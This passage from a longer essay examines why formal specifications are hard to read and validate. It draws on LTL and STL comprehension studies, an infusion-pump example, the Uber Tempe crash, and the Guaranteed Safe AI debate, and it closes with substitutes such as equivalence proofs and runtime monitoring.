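| Riemann hypothesis | A few lines, plus the definition of the zeta function | About 17 million lines |
| seL4 in 2009 | 4,900 lines of specification | About 200,000 lines |

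The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and its specification is more than half as long. At an illustrative rate of 150 lines an hour, reading the specification carefully once would take about 33 hours. The seL4 team made some 300 changes to the specification while proving that a more detailed version of the design matched it, although not all of them corrected errors. The kernel is small compared with a web browser or a hospital's record system.

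De Millo, Lipton and Perlis predicted much of this difficulty in 1979, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They argued that a theorem earns trust as mathematicians discuss its published proof, retell it, simplify it and use it in their own work. Proofs about programs would miss this scrutiny because nobody would read them. Specifications of real programs miss it too, because they are long and full of arbitrary detail. The paper imagines a programmer who gives a verifier a 300-line specification and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". He has little reason to be reassured, since he can't read the proof and nobody else will.

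Machine checking answers the part of the objection that concerns proofs. Mathematicians' review of each other's proofs is also slow and sometimes fails. After Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's theorem in June 1993, reviewers worked for two months before a question from one of them exposed a serious gap, which took Wiles about a year to repair. When a large prize for the theorem was announced in 1908, people submitted 621 wrong proofs in the first year. A proof assistant's kernel can reject wrong proofs without taking up mathematicians' time.

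But checking a proof with a kernel doesn't explain it. The mathematician James Maynard has pointed out that no human yet fully understands the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports Alpöge as saying that he presented the argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it. This is a loss to mathematicians, who want to know why a theorem is true. A hospital needs to know only that the pump satisfies its clause, at least until someone has to understand the code in order to change it.

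The argument still applies to specifications. Running a kernel cannot show whether a 300-line specification expresses what the programmer wanted. The Riemann statement had been through the social process, since experts had examined it and built on its definitions, but a clause that one manufacturer writes for one pump may have only one reader.

### Notation that misleads

A short formula can also mislead its readers. Engineers often write properties of systems in linear temporal logic, or LTL, which adds four operators to ordinary logic:

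```
G x      x is true at every step from now on
F x      x is true at some step, now or later
X x      x is true at the next step
x U y    y is true at some step, now or later, and x is true at every step before it
```

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested how well people understand these operators in *Little Tricky Logic*. They used answers from 90 students to design the questions, then tested 57 more students, 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, and finally 11 students who reasoned aloud. Participants translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas.

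| Readers | Wrong translations, formula to English | Wrong translations, English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out `G`. Suppose `high` means that the pump's total for the last hour exceeds 4.88 mL, and `off` means that the motor is off:

```
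high → off         if the total is too high at the first step, the motor is off then
G (high → off)     at every step, if the total is too high, the motor is off
```

A new pump starts with a total of zero, so it satisfies the first formula no matter what it does afterwards. Some participants misread a formula about the first step as applying to every step. An engineer who reads the first formula that way will approve a clause that allows any overdose.

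`U`, which stands for "until", causes a different error. Half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 thought at some point that `x U y` could be true even if `y` never happened. The clause `alarm U acknowledged` requires the alarm to sound until a nurse acknowledges it, but it also requires that a nurse eventually does so, which no pump can guarantee. A reader who missed the second requirement would approve the clause, and engineers might then waste days trying to prove it.

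If an AI model writes the formulas, people mainly have to read them, and reading had the lower error rates. But even the researchers, most of whom worked on formal methods, got about one reading in seven wrong, on formulas far shorter than a real specification. Better notation may help a little. Greenman and colleagues renamed the `X` operator from "after" to "next_state", and their data suggest that this reduced confusion. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a later paper by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, covers five further surveys and again reports mistakes even among experts.

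Knowing what each symbol means isn't enough to judge a specification. Siu and colleagues gave 62 adults a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. Each person saw 30 starting positions, each with a specification for the blue team's moves written in signal temporal logic, which adds exact time limits and measured quantities to temporal logic. A specification was valid if every plan that satisfied it won the game for blue. An invalid specification was either contradictory, so no plan could satisfy it, or too weak, so some plan that satisfied it would lose.

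Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards "valid" and misjudged weak specifications more often than not. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. An engineer could approve the pump's clock-hour clause the same way, by imagining an ordinary morning when the limit works.

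Participants saw each specification as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. They preferred the text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so the unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main problem. People seem to find it hard to think through everything a rule allows, even when it is in English.

Most of the 62 participants were members of the public, and only 13 rated themselves as familiar with formal methods. Familiarity improved scores, so the 45% is a poor estimate of how trained engineers would perform on their own system. But the familiar group was about equally confident whether its answers were right or wrong, which is worrying in people who sign off specifications. In a follow-up also called *STL*, Hurley et al. (2024) reported an average of 65%. Active learning, a standard teaching method, made no significant difference with or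 without feedback.

Siu and colleagues also describe older studies of Z, another specification language. Computer scientists trained in Z often fell back on everyday reasoning, especially when a specification mentioned real things. If this carries over to the pump, people might read a variable named `safe` less carefully than one named `p`. In the Z studies, years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did.

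### Requirements that resist formal statement

The rule "a car must stop before reaching any pedestrian in its path" is easy to write and understand. But the software receives only camera pixels and distance measurements, and nobody knows how to define a pedestrian in those terms. A definition would have to include people in wheelchairs and people carrying umbrellas, and exclude statues and posters.

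Engineers therefore label thousands of images and train a model to recognize pedestrians. They can then prove that the car brakes whenever the model reports a pedestrian, but this is no longer the original requirement. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman walking her bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. The car would therefore have satisfied a rule about reported pedestrians without braking for her.

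Researchers have other ways to prove things about a learned component. A common choice is robustness, which says that small changes to an image x don't change the answer:

```
for every image x' within distance ε of x:    class(x') = class(x)
```

This property is precise, and tools can prove it for some networks. But it compares the model's answers only with each other, not with what is actually on the road. If the model mistakes the woman for a bicycle, the property can still be true, which then means the model makes the same mistake for every similar image.

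Usability is another example. Suppose the hospital requires that a tired nurse be able to set the right dose. Engineers can prove that the screen always shows the number entered and that no change takes effect without confirmation. But a nurse can still type 50 instead of 5.0, see 50 on the screen, confirm it and give ten times the intended dose, even though the pump satisfies both properties. The proof doesn't establish how often nurses make this mistake, so somebody has to watch them use the pump.

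The usual response is to formalize the parts that have an exact meaning and test the rest. This works as long as everyone remembers which parts were formalized and which were tested. If the requirements list marks "usable by a tired nurse" as verified because the two clauses about the screen have proofs, the trace link is accurate, but the requirement as a whole has not been verified.

### Domain assumptions that are easy to read and false

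The pump's domain assumptions are four short sentences in English, and a nurse can easily understand "No drug reaches the patient by another route." But she can't tell from reading it whether it is true of the patient in bed six, who may also be getting the drug from a second drip.

Suppose the flow sensor has aged and now reads 10% low. When it shows 4.88 mL, the patient has received about 5.42 mL, and the code has not stopped the motor. The code still meets its specification and the proof is still valid, but the statement in W that the sensor is accurate to within 0.1 mL is now false. It was true when the pump left the factory, and rechecking the proof would not reveal the change.

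A missing assumption is worse than a wrong one because readers have no line to question. The requirement limits the volume of liquid, which limits the dose only if the drug is at the expected strength. If the pharmacy supplies a bag at double strength, 5 mL contains twice the intended dose, but W includes no assumption about strength. A test of legibility should therefore include copies with an assumption deleted as well as copies with one altered. Even then, the engineers can delete only assumptions they have thought of.

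### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed using the same kind of argument for AI systems that act in the world. Their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces either a proof that the system meets the specification under that world model or a bound on the probability that it doesn't. The world model corresponds to W and the safety specification to R.

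Suppose a learned model chooses each patient's dose, and the safety specification limits the concentration of the drug in the blood. A very simple world model would be:

```
dC/dt = u/V − k·C          at a steady rate u, C settles at u / (k·V)
```

Here C is the concentration, u is the rate at which the pump gives the drug, V is the volume through which the drug spreads, and k is the rate at which the body removes it. The verifier needs limits on k. As an invented example, suppose the model assumes that k is at least 0.2 per hour, so the proof covers every patient at or above that limit. A patient with failing kidneys might have a k of 0.05, and at the same steady pump rate the concentration would settle at four times the level it would reach with a k of 0.2. A pharmacologist can read this model in a minute, but she needs measurements of real patients to know whether 0.2 is low enough.

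Andrew Dickson criticized such proposals the same year, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. His main objections are these:

- A proof is about symbols, and the physical world is not a system of symbols.
- The threats that worry people most are too complex to model. To prove that a machine for making DNA can't produce anything harmful, for example, the model would have to cover what DNA does in the human body.
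- Nobody can measure the starting state of such a system accurately enough.
- Users can't check a guarantee about a physical device just by running a proof checker. Somebody has to inspect the device, and keep inspecting it.
- AI is unlikely to remove these obstacles soon enough to matter.

The first objection repeats Fetzer's point about programs, and Dalrymple and colleagues can accept it because they claim guarantees only relative to the world model. They answer the next two by arguing that a model can be useful without being exact. It can allow a wide range of behaviour, as the limit on k does, and a proof then covers everything in the range. Engineers design bridges this way. A narrower property can also avoid the difficult part of the model. For example, engineers can prove, without modelling any biology, that the DNA machine makes only sequences on an approved list, although experts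 still have to decide what goes on the list.

Dickson's point about inspection still holds after these replies, and it also applies to the pump. His last objection looks weaker after the proofs of 2026, but only where the obstacle was writing the proof. Where the obstacle is missing data, such as measurements of a patient's kidneys, even millions of lines of Lean do not help.

The replies seem good enough to make the approach worth trying for a pump or a DNA machine. They are much less convincing for an AI agent that sends email, writes software and persuades people, because its world model would have to include how people respond. An AI-written description of that could run to millions of lines. The Fermat proof is just as long, but its length isn't a problem because its final statement doesn't depend on the contents of the middle. But a wrong line anywhere in a world model could make the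 conclusion false, so the whole text would need checking against reality.

### What can replace direct reading

People have several ways to learn about a specification that they can't read, and each leaves them with something to judge or trust.

| Substitute | What a tool does | What people still judge or trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Proving expected consequences** | Derives short statements from a long specification | That the chosen statements cover what matters |
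| **Examples and counterexamples** | Finds behaviour that the specification allows or forbids | Whether each case is acceptable, and whether the important cases came up |
| **Two formalizations proved equivalent** | Proves that both allow the same behaviour | That the authors didn't share a misreading |
| **A narrower safety property** | Proves something simpler than the requirement | That the simpler property prevents the harm |
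| **Runtime monitoring** | Compares measurements with the assumptions while the system runs | The monitor's own sensors, and the safety of whatever it does in response |

The first three methods provide evidence about the specification, while the last two help when the problem lies in the requirement or the world. All except monitoring also depend on the checker or search tool.

One way to check a long specification is to prove that it has the consequences people expect. The seL4 researchers proved in 2011 that their specification enforces integrity, meaning roughly that no program can change data without permission. A reader can study the definition of integrity and the theorem's conditions instead of all 4,900 lines of the specification. The choice of consequence matters because a faulty specification can share some consequences with the correct one. The pump's limit of 5 mL in any hour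 implies that a patient gets at most 120 mL a day, but so does the faulty clause that limits each clock hour to 5 mL. Trying to prove "at most 5 mL between 9:55 and 10:05" would expose the faulty clause, because the proof would fail. The usual test for contradictions has to come first, since any consequence can be proved from a contradictory specification.

Deciding whether one particular run obeys a formula is easier than reasoning about every possible run. When Siu and colleagues reanalysed Greenman's data on single runs, they found higher accuracy than in their own experiment, although Greenman's participants had more training and only two answers to choose from. Participants again did worse at spotting a mismatch than at confirming a match. A tool should therefore show cases the specification forbids as well as cases it allows. Siu and colleagues also suggest giving people several specifications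 and asking which is right, because people shown only one tend to accept it.

**Equivalent formalizations.** An equivalence proof is most useful when one version is much easier to read. For example, a formal description of the pump might keep a running total, which means it must handle restarts and missing readings. A simpler version defines the total as the sum of the last 3,600 readings. Once a tool has proved the two equivalent, the engineers need to read only the simpler one. The proof won't reveal a mistake that both versions share, like the one in the six AI models' programs that copied a file in the wrong direction. A second version based on the old program or an existing test can also inherit faults from that source.

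**Narrower properties.** In *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry suggest specifying what the whole car does instead of what its vision component recognizes. For example, the car could have to keep enough distance to stop before any object that its sensors report, whatever the object is:

```
stopping distance = v·r + v² / (2b)
```

Here v is the speed, r is the delay before the brakes act, and b is the deceleration. At 50 km/h, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 21 metres. If a wet road halves the deceleration, it needs about 34. This rule doesn't mention pedestrians, so it would have applied to the woman in Tempe under any of the labels the system gave her. The rule still depends on the sensors and the road. It also makes the car brake for a drifting plastic bag, which could cause a rear-end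 collision, so somebody has to decide how much unnecessary braking is acceptable.

**Monitoring.** Of these substitutes, only monitoring can reveal that an assumption has become false after the proof was finished. For example, the drug bag could hang from a scale. If the flow sensor shows 4.88 mL and the bag has lost 5.42 mL, a monitor can sound an alarm and stop the motor. This rule is short enough for anyone to read. But the scale can't detect a second drip or a double-strength bag, and it can be miscalibrated too. Stopping the motor also has to be safe. A patient can usually manage for a while without pain relief, but stopping a drug that maintains blood pressure could kill them.

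A manufacturer might be tempted to leave out the scale once it has a proof. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis warned in 1979 that people who believe a system is provably right tend to remove the redundancy they built in when they were less sure. The proof assumes an accurate sensor, so the scale is most useful when the sensor is inaccurate, the one case the proof doesn't cover.
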